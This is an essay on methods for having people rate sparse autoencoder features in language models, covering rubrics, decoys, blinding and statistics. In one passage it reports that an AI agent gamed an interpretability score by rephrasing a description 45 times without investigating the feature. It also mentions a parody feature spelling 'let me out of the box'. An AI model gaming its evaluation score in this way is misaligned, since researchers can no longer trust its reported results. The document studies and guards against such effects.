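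Rating studies cover too many features for each one to be examined as closely as the "board" feature was. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They covered all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and one layer each of two other models. Two of the authors collectively inspected 420 features, 30 chosen at random from each SAE's live features (those that fired at least once in 100,000 inputs).

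A feature counted as interpretable only if all 20 top-activating examples and the weaker ones shared a clear pattern.

| SAE | Rated interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 0, 2 and 4 | 97% each | about 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, layers 5 and 10 | 80% each | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3, 6 and 9 | 77% each | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 70% | 51–85% |
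| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 63% | 44–80% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 60% | 41–77% |
| Two-layer model, layer 1 | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 66% | 47–83% |

The average for GPT-2 Small is 80%. The intervals are wide because the sample had only 30 features, and they account for sampling error but not for wrong verdicts. The researchers expected raters to miss some abstract features and to be overconfident about some that were really polysemantic. They did not estimate how common either error was, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 80%. They also reported no measure of how often the two raters would have agreed.

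Requiring a description to fit all 20 examples rules out those that fit only some of them. But a rater can still meet this requirement by trying many descriptions until one happens to fit, or by making a description so broad that it would fit almost any text.

### Scoring on new examples

Raters usually judge a description on the same examples that suggested it. Suppose a feature's ten examples have nothing in common, and a rater thinks of 20 possible descriptions, each with an independent 30% chance of fitting any one example. The best of the 20 will fit at least six examples 62% of the time and at least five 96% of the time, but it would fit an average of only three out of ten new examples. An honest rater may therefore report a consistency of six out of ten for a feature with no pattern.

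Automated work on SAE features provides some evidence of this kind of selection. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once rephrased a description 45 times to gain 2% on its score, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description outperformed both the agent and Delphi, and they saw this as gaming the score. For human raters, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much consistency falls when a description is applied to new firing examples.

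A rater can fix this by writing the description from half of the examples and scoring it on the other half. With 20 examples, the rater could read those ranked 1, 3, 5 and so on, commit to a description, and only then read the rest. Alternating ranks means the feature activates about equally strongly on both halves. If duplicate passages remain in the list, the same text could appear in both halves. Having a second person do the scoring removes the first rater's temptation to reinterpret the description while scoring.

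Setting aside ten examples to test a description leaves the rater with fewer to work from, and ten is still a small test. A description that fits only 74% of such examples has a 5% chance of fitting all ten.

The closest published design is in *C²R* (2026), a paper on an SAE training method. Three annotators each read the examples for 30 features, wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and then predicted which of 15 unseen passages would make it fire. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model doing the same task, 97.3% of the time. The paper does not report how often the annotators' predictions were correct, so it doesn't show how well their descriptions fit the new passages.

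### Descriptions that are too broad

Scoring a description only on new examples where the feature fires does not show whether the description is too broad. "Lengths of time" would score well, but so would "things people do" or "text". For SAE features, precision is the share of firings that fit the description, and sensitivity is the share of fitting inputs on which the feature fires. Widening a description raises precision and lowers sensitivity, but a score based on firing examples alone goes up with precision and does not measure the loss of sensitivity.

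A rating can depend on how broad a description the rater accepts. Kissane and colleagues also judged attention heads, the components of an attention layer, by reading the ten features most associated with each head. For one head, all ten seemed to track what a passage was about. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers note that it could plausibly count as a monosemantic "context" head under a broader grouping.

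Instructions can push raters towards broad descriptions. *C²R* told the language model to cover "most or all activating words" in its explanation, but told the human annotators to cover all of them. If one example is noise, an annotator who follows this literally has to widen the description to include it.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains language models to describe features, reports that an existing description of one feature was too broad. The description was about third-person singular verbs, but text written to match it did not make the feature fire. The feature actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

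The paper also tested whether people could use feature descriptions. Three annotators read a description and two passages with similar meanings, then picked the passage they thought activated the feature. One activated it strongly and the other not at all. On average, they got 31 out of 50 right with Neuronpedia's descriptions and 43.67 with the paper's own, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The test shows that a plausible description can be of little help in choosing between passages with similar meanings, but it does not distinguish descriptions that are too broad from those that are wrong.

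A description can also be too narrow. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested model-written descriptions of features in Meta's open model Llama 3.1. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", and one about exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on a camera's exposure setting. They found these cases by writing new passages that used the same words in other senses.

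Psychologists have used Wason's 2-4-6 task to study how people test their guesses. Participants are told that 2-4-6 fits a rule, and they try to discover the rule by proposing other sequences of three numbers and learning whether those fit. The rule is "ascending numbers", but only about 20% of people get it right on their first attempt, according to Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then test sequences such as 4-6-8. These always fit, so the participants become more confident in a guess that is too narrow.

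A rater who types in only sentences that fit "cooking times" has the same problem, and will never find out about the glue. Those sentences can show that the description is too broad, if the feature doesn't fire on some of them. The rater can find out that it is too narrow only from examples, on the dashboard or in new text, where the feature fires but the description doesn't fit.

Wason's task also shows how much the choice of non-firing examples can matter. In another version, participants look for two rules, one for ascending sequences and one for all others, and see an example of each. Branchini and colleagues report that about 75% succeeded when the example of the other rule was 6-4-2, compared with about 34% for 9-8-1 and 20% for 4-4-4. The sequence 6-4-2 differs from the ascending example, 2-4-6, only in the order of its numbers. For the invented feature, the equivalent non-firing example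 is a length of time in a story.

Raters can also produce such contrasts themselves. In an experiment by Branchini and colleagues, some participants listed the properties of 2-4-6 and then the opposite of each, to use in their tests. This nearly doubled the success rate. A rater could do the same with "instruction" and "length of time".

### Patterns in unrelated examples

People often see patterns where there are none. *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) found that some people perceive patterns in random coin tosses, and that telling people to search for patterns affects how much they perceive. Raters are usually told to search for patterns. The instructions in *C²R* begin by telling annotators that each unit fires on a particular word, part of a word or concept, and give them no way to answer that they found no pattern.

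An April Fools' parody from 2024 makes fun of where this can lead. It presents a made-up result in which one feature's activations, converted into Morse code, spell "let me out of the box".

The best measurement comes from the sets of random sentences in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of these sets and only one did in another 38%, so a single annotator saw a pattern in about a third of them on average. Some of these patterns were probably real, because texts in the same corpus tend to share topics and a pattern had to cover only three of the ten sentences. The patterns found in random sets covered about five sentences on average, compared with about seven for neurons. A higher minimum would have removed many of the patterns in random sets.

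Sets like these are called decoys, and they make it possible to correct the results. Suppose raters always notice a real pattern, and see a false one in a share *f* of the sets without one. If a share *p* of features have a real pattern, the share rated as having one is

$$r = p + (1 - p)f, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{r - f}{1 - f}$$

A single annotator in the BERT study found patterns in 84% of the neuron sets and 33% of the random sets, which gives a *p* of 76%. Counting only the sets where both annotators found a pattern gives a *p* of 77%. The two estimates are similar after correcting for false alarms, even though the criteria have very different false alarm rates.

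For SAE features, researchers could build a decoy by taking each passage from a different feature and keeping its highlighting. If they highlighted random tokens instead, experienced raters might recognise the decoys at once. Rating studies of SAE features do not seem to have used such decoys. A related control is to swap descriptions between features. Raters who find a feature's examples consistent with another feature's description are being too generous. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar shuffle to get a baseline for one of its automated scores. Decoys and swaps check only the rater. To test what can be inferred about the model from a rating, researchers can use SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

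Raters should also be free to give no interpretation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues allowed this by asking for an explanation only where one applied. A separate answer may also be useful for examples that seem alike in a way the rater can't describe. In *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, a brain-imaging study, 19 participants judged whether three words were related. They recognised related words more often than chance even when they could not name the link, so such an impression carries some information.

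### The order of the examples

Dashboards usually show the strongest examples first. In the invented feature, these are all recipes, and a rater who settles on "cooking" early might treat the glue as an exception instead of a reason to reconsider. This is a form of anchoring, in which early information influences later judgments too much.

Wason's task partly supports this, since the example 2-4-6 leads most people to rules that are too specific. Branchini and colleagues also cite experiments in which people became less sensitive to conflicting information after making a decision. *Intuition and Insight*, a review of research on problem solving, describes a model in which someone's initial view of a problem biases later attempts and has to be overcome. None of this work used SAE features, and no one seems to have tested whether the order of examples changes people's interpretations. In the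 closest observation, which is about a language model, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that their agent kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started over.

Researchers could easily test whether the order of examples affects raters' descriptions by showing the same examples to two groups in opposite orders. Until someone does, it would be sensible to shuffle the examples separately for each rater and ask raters to read all of them before writing anything.

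### What the rater knows

Raters can only recognise patterns in text they understand. Ronge and colleagues studied a feature that fires on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. A rater who reads no Japanese would see some passages about coffee and others full of unfamiliar characters, and might well call the feature polysemantic. The feature did not fire on "portafilter" or "ristretto", and only someone who knows these are coffee terms would notice the gap.

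Lack of knowledge can also make a description too vague. Neuronpedia labels one feature in *SAEExplainer* "Technical terms related to databases and software development", while the paper's description is about code that fills databases with initial data and changes their structure. A rater who cannot program would probably write something like Neuronpedia's label.

Language models also miss patterns. Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings", but the feature fired on tokens ending in "u", which a person might have spotted quickly.

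These are individual cases, and no published experiment seems to have compared specialists with other raters on the same SAE features, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could still reduce it by sending features that fire mostly on code, chemistry or Japanese to raters who can read that material, or by adding translations checked by a native speaker. Where neither is practical, raters need to be able to answer "I can't judge this" separately from "there is no pattern", so that their own ignorance does not count against the feature. Specialists will also think of more possible patterns than other raters, which makes it more important to score their descriptions on examples they have not seen.

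## Turning judgments into scores

After interpreting a feature, raters have to rate how good the interpretation is, either with a number or by choosing from a few fixed answers. Researchers need these ratings to compare SAEs or to report what share of an SAE's features people can interpret. A feature's score can be very different under another rubric, and features with quite different faults can get the same score even when raters use a single rubric.

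### Anthropic's 2023 rubric

Bricken and colleagues used a six-step rubric. The rater first forms an interpretation from the promoted tokens and from examples in all the activation intervals. Each of the other five steps produces a number.

| What the rater scores | Range |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
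| Whether a gap in effect size separates the promoted tokens that fit from those that don't | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The ranges add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14. A rater can give the point for a gap only if some promoted tokens don't fit, and in that case the promoted tokens can't get the full 3.

Suppose a feature for legal deadlines raises the score of "days" by 2.0, "notice" by 1.8 and "banana" by 0.3. "Banana" doesn't fit, but the feature's effect on it is so much smaller that it may be noise, so the feature gets the extra point for the gap item. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Its strongest effects were on tokens typical of base64, while most of its other effects seemed to be interference.

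Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had written the rubric with Nick Turner, did all the scoring blind. He scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, judging each interval against the interpretation of the whole unit. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered features "quite interpretable" if they scored above 8, a cut-off they called very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones.

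Quirks of the scoring are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 12 versus 0. But they could easily affect a comparison of two SAEs, or what a score of 12 means.

### What a total can hide

A rater who can't form an interpretation has nothing to be confident about and nothing to compare the tokens with, so the total score is 0. At least half of the neurons scored 0, and the rubric doesn't distinguish between them. Some may have fired on nothing recognisable, and others on several clear but unrelated things. The conversation feature described earlier would also score 0, because its examples, though plainly alike, are hard to put into words.

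Different faults can also cancel out. A feature with full marks on everything scores 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14. A feature with some promoted tokens that don't fit, but with a clear gap in effect size, also scores 14 (3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3). This tie is defensible if the odd tokens are noise. Lower totals are much harder to interpret. For example, 19 combinations of item scores add up to 12, even if one rules out the gap point when no promoted token fits. One of them has full marks on everything except the activating tokens, which score 3 out of 5.

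An interval can score 9, above the cut-off of 8, even if none of its activating tokens fit the rater's interpretation, because confidence, promoted tokens and specificity can each add 3 points. This could easily happen in an interval of weak activations, since the rater bases the interpretation on the whole range and the strong examples may make them confident in it.

Even the interpretation "text" could score 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 11, because every activating and promoted token would fit it and the rater could be entirely confident. No sensible rater would write this, but the scoring also favours descriptions that are only somewhat too broad, since widening a description can gain up to five points for consistency and lose at most three for specificity.

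Raters can also gain points by being too specific. Both "lengths of time" and "how long to do something, in instructions" fitted all eight examples of the invented feature in the discussion of interpretations. The second would score higher for specificity whether or not it is right, because the rubric's specificity item measures only how narrow the wording is. Kim and colleagues point out that activating examples do not test whether an explanation is specific to those activations.

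The item for promoted tokens suits the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where features act directly on the next-token scores. In larger models, what a feature responds to and what it promotes often differ. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared the two for 215 features of Gemma 2 2B and found that they had the same meaning in only 29.3% of features. In 63.7%, the meanings were different but linked. One feature, for example, fires on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". In the remaining 7%, the meanings had no evident link. One of these features fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

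Under the 2023 rubric, one rater might give the tourism feature a 3 for its promoted tokens because destinations go with tourism, and another might give it a 0 because "Malibu" doesn't mean tourism. The "progress" feature would lose points even if its interpretation described its firings perfectly. The 7% is probably too low for features in general, since the paper included only features with good descriptions of both their inputs and their outputs.

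Finally, the 412 scores are not 412 independent pieces of evidence. There were about 2.5 intervals per unit, and intervals from the same feature share an interpretation. They will usually have the same scores for confidence, promoted tokens and specificity, so only the item for activating tokens is likely to vary much. If scores from the same unit had a correlation of 0.8 and every unit had the same number of intervals, the effective sample size would be

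$$\frac{412}{1 + (2.54 - 1) \times 0.8} \approx 184$$

This doesn't change the medians, but error bars that treated the intervals as independent would be about a third too narrow.

### Simpler scales

Most later studies used fewer items. The table shows how four scales might treat the conversation feature and the invented deadline feature. The rater labelled the deadline feature confidently, although only six of its ten examples fit the label. We assume that its promoted tokens fit.

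| Scale | Deadline feature | Conversation feature |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Maybe or No to "is it interpretable?" | Yes or Maybe | No |
| 0 to 100 | perhaps 60 | perhaps 60 |
| Anthropic's 2023 total, 0 to 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Anthropic's 2024 consistency scale, 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two Anthropic scales rank the features in opposite orders, but neither is wrong. The 2023 total depends on having an interpretation, while the 2024 scale depends only on whether there is a clear pattern.

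"Yes", "Maybe" or "No" answers, like those in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, are quick to give, and a result such as "60% Yes" is easy to understand. But they don't show why a feature failed. A "Maybe" could come from a rater who is unsure or from one who is certain that the feature has two meanings.

A scale from 0 to 100, like the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, lets raters make finer distinctions. But unless the researchers describe some of the levels, two raters may give the same feature a 60 and a 75 even if they judge it the same way, and nobody can tell from a score of 60 how many examples fit the feature.

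Scales from 1 to 5 are short enough for researchers to describe every level. Anthropic's 2024 comparison of SAE designs used two, one for activation consistency and one for complexity. On the complexity scale, a feature for the token "(" gets 1, one for website URLs gets 3, and one for "feelings of togetherness" gets 5. The team kept the scales separate, which matters because complexity doesn't measure quality. A feature that fires on every opening bracket and nothing else is perfectly interpretable, but its low complexity would lower a combined score.

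The team scored 100 features this way and found no discernible difference between the designs. They said their error bars were probably too narrow, because a couple of unintelligible features can change the average a lot.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) shows the same difficulty with averages. It used Anthropic's consistency scale in a blind evaluation of 50 features from each of two differently trained SAEs.

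| Consistency score | New method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

The two SAEs had mean scores of 3.54 and 3.52. Most features were good, but a sizeable minority had no pattern at all. Only 12 of the 100 features got a 3, the score for a clear pattern with several exceptions, so the means don't describe a typical feature. The full distribution shows this, as does the share of features that scored at least 4, which was 62% for one SAE and 60% for the other.

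Other researchers have given the same scale to model judges, with different instructions on whether and when to interpret the feature. In *Llama Scope* (2024), the judge returns only a number. In *Breaking the Block* (2025), it scores the feature and then names it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), it writes a short explanation before giving the score.

It is usually best for human raters to write their interpretation before giving a score. Other people can then see which pattern the score refers to, which matters because two raters who both give a 5 may have seen different patterns. Writing the interpretation first also keeps raters from finding a pattern to justify a score they have already given.

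### Wording the levels

Rating levels can be ambiguous even when they are described. The table paraphrases the consistency levels in Anthropic's 2024 scale and the ones *SAEVerbalizer* gives its model judge.

| Score | Anthropic (2024) | *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear pattern without exceptions | Nearly every example has the same clear role |
| 4 | Clear pattern, one or two exceptions | A large majority have it, with minor variation |
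| 3 | Clear pattern, quite a few exceptions | One role recurs, but the evidence is substantially mixed |
| 2 | Broad theme without structure | Only a minority share a plausible role |
| 1 | No visible pattern | The highlighted tokens are mostly unrelated |

On Anthropic's scale, the top three levels depend on the number of exceptions and level 2 depends on how loose the theme is. If every example comes from a text about law but the highlighted words have nothing else in common, the broad theme suggests a 2 but the lack of exceptions suggests a 5. The meaning of "one or two" exceptions also depends on how many examples the rater sees, since two exceptions are 20% of ten examples but 2% of a hundred.

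The levels in *SAEVerbalizer* all describe how many of the examples have the same role, so they form a single scale. Under its instructions, the judge may not give a 5 for a vague role such as "important words" or "sentence endings". Examples with different words can be consistent if the words have the same role. Sharing a topic is not enough, so the law feature would get a low score.

A feature that tracks the topic of a passage may fire on many different words within it, which counts as inconsistency under that last rule. Researchers who want to count such features as interpretable would need a different rule.

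The judge scores consistency and specificity, and also marks whether each example fits the explanation. Marking fit separately is useful for polysemantic features. Suppose a feature fires on academic citations in half of its examples and on Korean text in the other half, and the explanation is "academic citations, Korean text". Every example fits, because the instructions allow a match with any item in a list. But the consistency and specificity scores are low, because the examples don't share one role and the instructions treat a list of unrelated things as a poor explanation. Under Anthropic's 2023 rubric, a rater who accepted the list as an interpretation could give it full marks for consistency.

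Before using the judge, the researchers checked by hand 200 features from an SAE on Gemma 3 27B, along with their explanations on Neuronpedia. They found a coherent pattern in only 45 features, and the explanation was accurate for 23 of those. The other 22 just needed a better explanation. If the researchers had asked only whether each feature had a good explanation, the score would have been 11.5%, and they might have blamed the SAE for all of the failures.

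Human raters could use these levels with a few changes. "A large majority" might mean seven examples out of ten to one rater and nine to another. It is easier to have raters mark each example and then count the marks.

### Building a rubric

Researchers should first write down what they want to measure. "Whether a person can say what makes the feature fire, across its whole range of activations" is better than "interpretability", which is too vague. The more specific wording makes clear that raters need examples of weak activations as well as strong ones, and that the measure doesn't cover the tokens the feature promotes.

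Explainability, internal consistency and specificity can then each have their own item. In the rubric below, a rater writes an interpretation from one set of examples and marks which of ten new examples share the pattern. The number marked is the consistency score. A rater who recognises a pattern but can't describe it still marks the examples. The other items each have four levels.

| Score | Explainability | Specificity | Promoted tokens |
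|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rater sees no pattern | The interpretation would fit most passages: "things people do" | They have no theme |
| 2 | The examples seem alike, but the rater can't say how | It covers a whole subject or class of words: "law", "verbs" | Their theme has no evident link to the interpretation |
| 3 | The rater can describe a pattern, but another description fits as well | It covers one kind of thing: "deadlines" | Their theme is different, but the rater can explain the link |
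| 4 | The rater can describe a pattern, and no other description fits as well | It covers one kind of thing in one setting: "deadlines in court papers" | They have the same meaning as the interpretation |

If there is no interpretation, the rater leaves the last two items blank. The form also needs an "I can't judge this" answer.

This explainability item replaces a general confidence rating with a question about rival descriptions. Confidence is worth recording, but it is not a sign that the interpretation is right. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of image features with about 440 participants, had people describe features and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. It separately measured how similar different people's descriptions were and how well each description matched the images. Low confidence and little agreement suggest an ambiguous feature, while high confidence in a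 description that doesn't match the images suggests a mistake. That mistake would earn three points for confidence under Anthropic's 2023 rubric.

Researchers should then have at least two raters try the rubric on perhaps 20 or 30 features that won't be used in the main study. Some should be difficult, because raters will agree about an easy one, such as an Arabic-script feature, under almost any rubric. Where the scores differ, the raters can explain their reasoning to each other. If they saw the same pattern but understood a level differently, the level needs better wording. If they saw different patterns, the feature itself may be ambiguous, and rewording the rubric until they agree would hide this.

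In *From Input to Output*, two researchers independently rated 40 features on separate five-point scales for how well the description of the input fitted, how well the description of the output fitted, and how plausible the proposed link between them was. Their plausibility ratings differed by at most one point for 92.5% of the features. They also labelled each link as the same meaning, a related meaning or no established connection, and chose the same label only 70% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the item for promoted tokens in the rubric above uses categories very similar to these labels, so it would probably need the most testing.

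A pilot can also reveal ways to get a high score with a poor interpretation. The automated scoring rule in the same paper went through three versions. The first gave credit for each of the ten most promoted tokens that a description covered, so a very broad description could get full marks. The second used more tokens and subtracted credit when the description also covered tokens that the feature suppressed, and the third also adjusted for differences between features in how far their effects moved the scores. The rule is

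$$S = \frac{P - N}{T}$$

where *T* is the total size of the promoting effects the researchers considered, *P* is the part of it that the description covers, and *N* is the total size of the suppressing effects it covers. Suppose the promoting effects add up to 10 and the suppressing effects to 6. "Place names" covers 8 of the first and 1 of the second, so it scores 0.7. "Words" covers everything and scores (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4. Without the subtraction, "words" would have won by 1.0 to 0.8. Human raters could apply the same rule, since dashboards usually show both lists.

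After the pilot, researchers should fix the rubric, including any cut-offs. Otherwise they can try several scales and report the one that favours their SAE, perhaps without realising it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated scoring, avoided this for one of its tests by registering in advance a two-level rubric as its main measure and a ten-level one as secondary. If researchers later find a serious problem with the rubric, they should change it, rescore everything and report both sets of results.

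### One feature, two rubrics

Two raters have read the eight examples about sauces, glue and bandages for the invented feature that fires on lengths of time. One described it as "how long to do something, in instructions" and the other as "lengths of time". They then see ten new examples from across the activation range. Six contain lengths of time in instructions, and the other four contain them in sentences like "The war lasted six years". The feature promotes "before" and "then". The raters keep their descriptions and score the feature on both rubrics.

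| Item | "How long to do something, in instructions" | "Lengths of time" |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's 2023 rubric** | | |
| Confidence (0–3) | 2 | 2 |
| Activating tokens (0–5) | 3 | 5 |
| Promoted tokens (0–3) | 3 | 2 |
| Gap in effect size (0–1) | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity (0–3) | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |
| **Rubric with separate items** | | |
| Explainability (1–4) | 3 | 3 |
| Examples that fit (out of 10) | 6 | 10 |
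| Specificity (1–4) | 4 | 3 |
| Promoted tokens (1–4) | 3 | 3 |

The raters have equal 2023 totals but disagree about what the feature means, and one of them is wrong about four of the ten examples. The first rater lost two points for these examples but regained both points through a narrower description and a better match with the promoted tokens.

The separate scores show the difference between the descriptions. The second is more useful to anyone who wants to know when the feature fires. The 2023 item scores would have shown this too, so the problem is reporting only the total. Neither rubric measures sensitivity, because the feature fired on all ten examples.

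### Whether to add up the items

Adding up scores assumes that a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, and that a point is worth the same on every item. This is reasonable when all the items are rough measures of the same thing, as in a vocabulary test. The errors in individual items then partly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than any single item. A total also makes it easy to rank many features.

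In a feature rubric, raters can often raise consistency by making a description broader, which lowers its specificity. The total score then depends on how many points the researchers assigned to each item. The 2023 rubric gives up to five points for consistency and up to three for specificity, with no evident reason for that ratio.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether a test's items belong together, could give false reassurance here. Suppose a rubric has four items. Half of the units have no interpretation and get 0 on all four. For the other half, each item is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, regardless of the other items. Among the units that people can interpret, the items are completely unrelated. But across all the units, the zeros give every pair of items a correlation of 0.75, and alpha is

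$$\alpha = \frac{4 \times 0.75}{1 + 3 \times 0.75} \approx 0.92$$

The high alpha here shows only that units without an interpretation score 0 on every item, although researchers would usually take such a value as good evidence that the items measure one thing. Researchers who want to use alpha should calculate it for the interpretable units alone.

Researchers who need a single verdict for each feature can set a minimum score for every item. *SAEVerbalizer* did this to choose training data, keeping only explanations that scored at least 4 for both consistency and specificity and fit at least 87.5% of the examples (seven out of eight). An interval with no matching tokens could not pass such a test, and neither could "text" as an interpretation. But a feature just below one minimum fails even if it is excellent otherwise, so studies that use minimums should also publish the item scores.

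Comparisons of SAEs also benefit from reporting the share of features that received a label separately from the coherence ratings, because readers would otherwise have to guess at labeling failures from a lower average. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had model judges rate 25 features from each of three SAEs and reported the two results separately. The judges labeled 100% of the features from the standard SAE, 96% from a moderately compressed one and 84% from a heavily compressed one, which left four of its 25 features without a label.

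### Rating or comparing

Researchers can have raters compare features instead of scoring each one on a scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit. They chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and a majority vote of three people decided each comparison.

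With comparisons, raters don't need to share a standard. If one person's scores are always 15 points higher than another's, both will still choose the same grid. Comparisons can also separate features that would all get the top score on a five-point scale.

But comparisons don't show how good either feature is. Suppose raters compare random features from two SAEs, always choose an interpretable feature over an uninterpretable one, and otherwise choose at random. If 90% of the features in the first SAE are interpretable and 80% in the second, the first wins 55% of the time. If the figures are 20% and 10%, the first also wins 55% of the time. Someone deciding whether to rely on either SAE would need to know which case applies.

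Comparing features also takes more work than rating them. Putting 100 features in order requires at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, even if raters never contradict themselves, while rating them takes 100 judgments. The question about similarity also favours simple features, because twenty highlighted opening brackets look more alike than twenty passages about togetherness, even if both features are perfectly consistent.

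Rating items separately is therefore better for most studies of SAE features, because researchers usually want to know how many features people can interpret. Adding comparisons is most useful when two SAEs both get high ratings and researchers want to know which is better. Raters should then compare features of similar complexity, so that one SAE isn't preferred only because it has more single-token features.

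## Raters, blinding and statistics

Two people using the same rubric can give the same feature different scores, and a rater's scores may change if they are tired or hope for a particular result. Researchers therefore have to choose and prepare their raters, hide information that could bias them, and collect enough ratings to tell real differences between SAEs from chance.

### Who does the rating

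Raters have often been authors of the study, as in the studies by Bricken and colleagues and by Kissane and colleagues. Authors know how to read a dashboard and recognise patterns, such as induction, that a newcomer would probably miss. But they usually hope their SAE will do well. Researchers from outside the project have similar skills and less at stake.

Features about specialist subjects may need specialist raters. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAEs for medical retrieval, had five medical experts read a description of a feature and a passage, then rate from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to fire on that passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, and the feature did fire on each of the three they got wrong. This is encouraging, but the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about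 ordinary features. The averaged ratings also don't show how well a single expert would have done.

The three annotators in *C²R* were recruited from a university and had high-school-level English. Their 30 features came from two kinds of SAE at five levels of sparsity, about three for each combination. That was enough for the intended rough check of a model judge, but far too few to compare the SAEs.

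Crowdworkers are cheaper still, but in the image study by Oikarinen and colleagues they made so many mistakes that the researchers had to combine several answers per image. Crowdworkers are best suited to narrow questions, such as whether a passage mentions a deadline. It can make sense for experienced researchers or specialists to write the interpretations and for other people to mark which new examples fit.

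All raters need practice, and they can practice on the features from the rubric's pilot. The practice set should include clear cases, a polysemantic feature, a decoy and some weak activations. Raters trained only on the new SAE's best features may learn to treat that SAE's typical features as the standard for a high score. Researchers should also publish the training material, because other teams may not get the same level of agreement from the rubric alone.

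### Random order and blinding

Raters' standards can drift as they work. If a rater scores all of one SAE's features before the other's, and becomes 0.3 points stricter on a five-point scale between the two halves, drift alone will make the first SAE appear 0.3 points better. That error is large compared with the 0.02-point difference between the two SAEs in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Shuffling the two SAEs' features together, in a new random order for each rater, turns the drift into noise that affects both SAEs alike.

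Random order also makes blinding easier. Raters should not know which SAE a feature came from, since they may expect a newer design to be better. They should also not know the layer or the site (the part of the layer whose activity the SAE reconstructs).

Leaving these details off the dashboard is often not enough, because raters can infer them from other information, most obviously the feature's number. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, most of the standard SAEs for two of the three sites in one model had 196,608 features, while most of the Gated SAEs, the new design, had 131,072. Raters who see the numbers can tell that any feature numbered above 131,072 comes from a standard SAE, and a third of the features in the larger SAEs are numbered that high.

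A histogram of activations can also reveal which type of SAE a feature came from. Standard SAEs produce many activations close to zero, whereas a Gated SAE can cut off everything below a threshold, which leaves a gap next to zero. Firing rates are a weaker clue. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that two newer designs had more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. But these features made up less than 0.06% of the features in any SAE, so a sample of 400 would usually contain none.

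To remove such clues, the researchers behind *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* numbered their 75 features from F01 to F75 and hid the design, the original position in the SAE and the firing rate. They also sampled from every firing-rate quartile of each SAE, so that no SAE was represented mainly by its rare features. The judges were language models, but the same dashboards would work for people.

The examples themselves are harder to disguise. Anthropic's team protected the blinding in its 2024 comparison by leaving out the weakest activations, but the ratings therefore didn't cover them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead showed examples from the full activation range.

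Raters can sometimes guess the layer too. *From Input to Output* reports that features in the first layer it studied often respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while some later layers have more features related to meaning. Guessing the layer does little harm if both SAEs in a comparison come from the same layer.

Ideally, raters also do not know what the researchers hope to show. In a well-blinded comparison, a rater who knows the hypothesis still can't favour either SAE. But if a study reports only that 80% of one SAE's features are interpretable, a generous rater raises that figure, and there is no second SAE whose score also rises. Mixing in decoys or neurons helps, because the rater then has to decide each time whether there is a pattern.

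Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which SAE each feature came from. With 100 features split equally between a new SAE and a baseline, someone guessing at random would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time. A high score can also occur when the blinding has worked, because raters who expect the new SAE to be better will attribute the clear features to it, and they will often be right if it really is better. Comparing guesses only among features with the same rating removes most of this effect.

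### Gated SAEs: a paired comparison

In 2024, Google DeepMind ran two of the more careful human comparisons of SAE designs. The first tested Gated SAEs. In a standard SAE, the penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the active ones fire too weakly. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature fires and how strongly it fires in separate steps, and applies the penalty only to the first.

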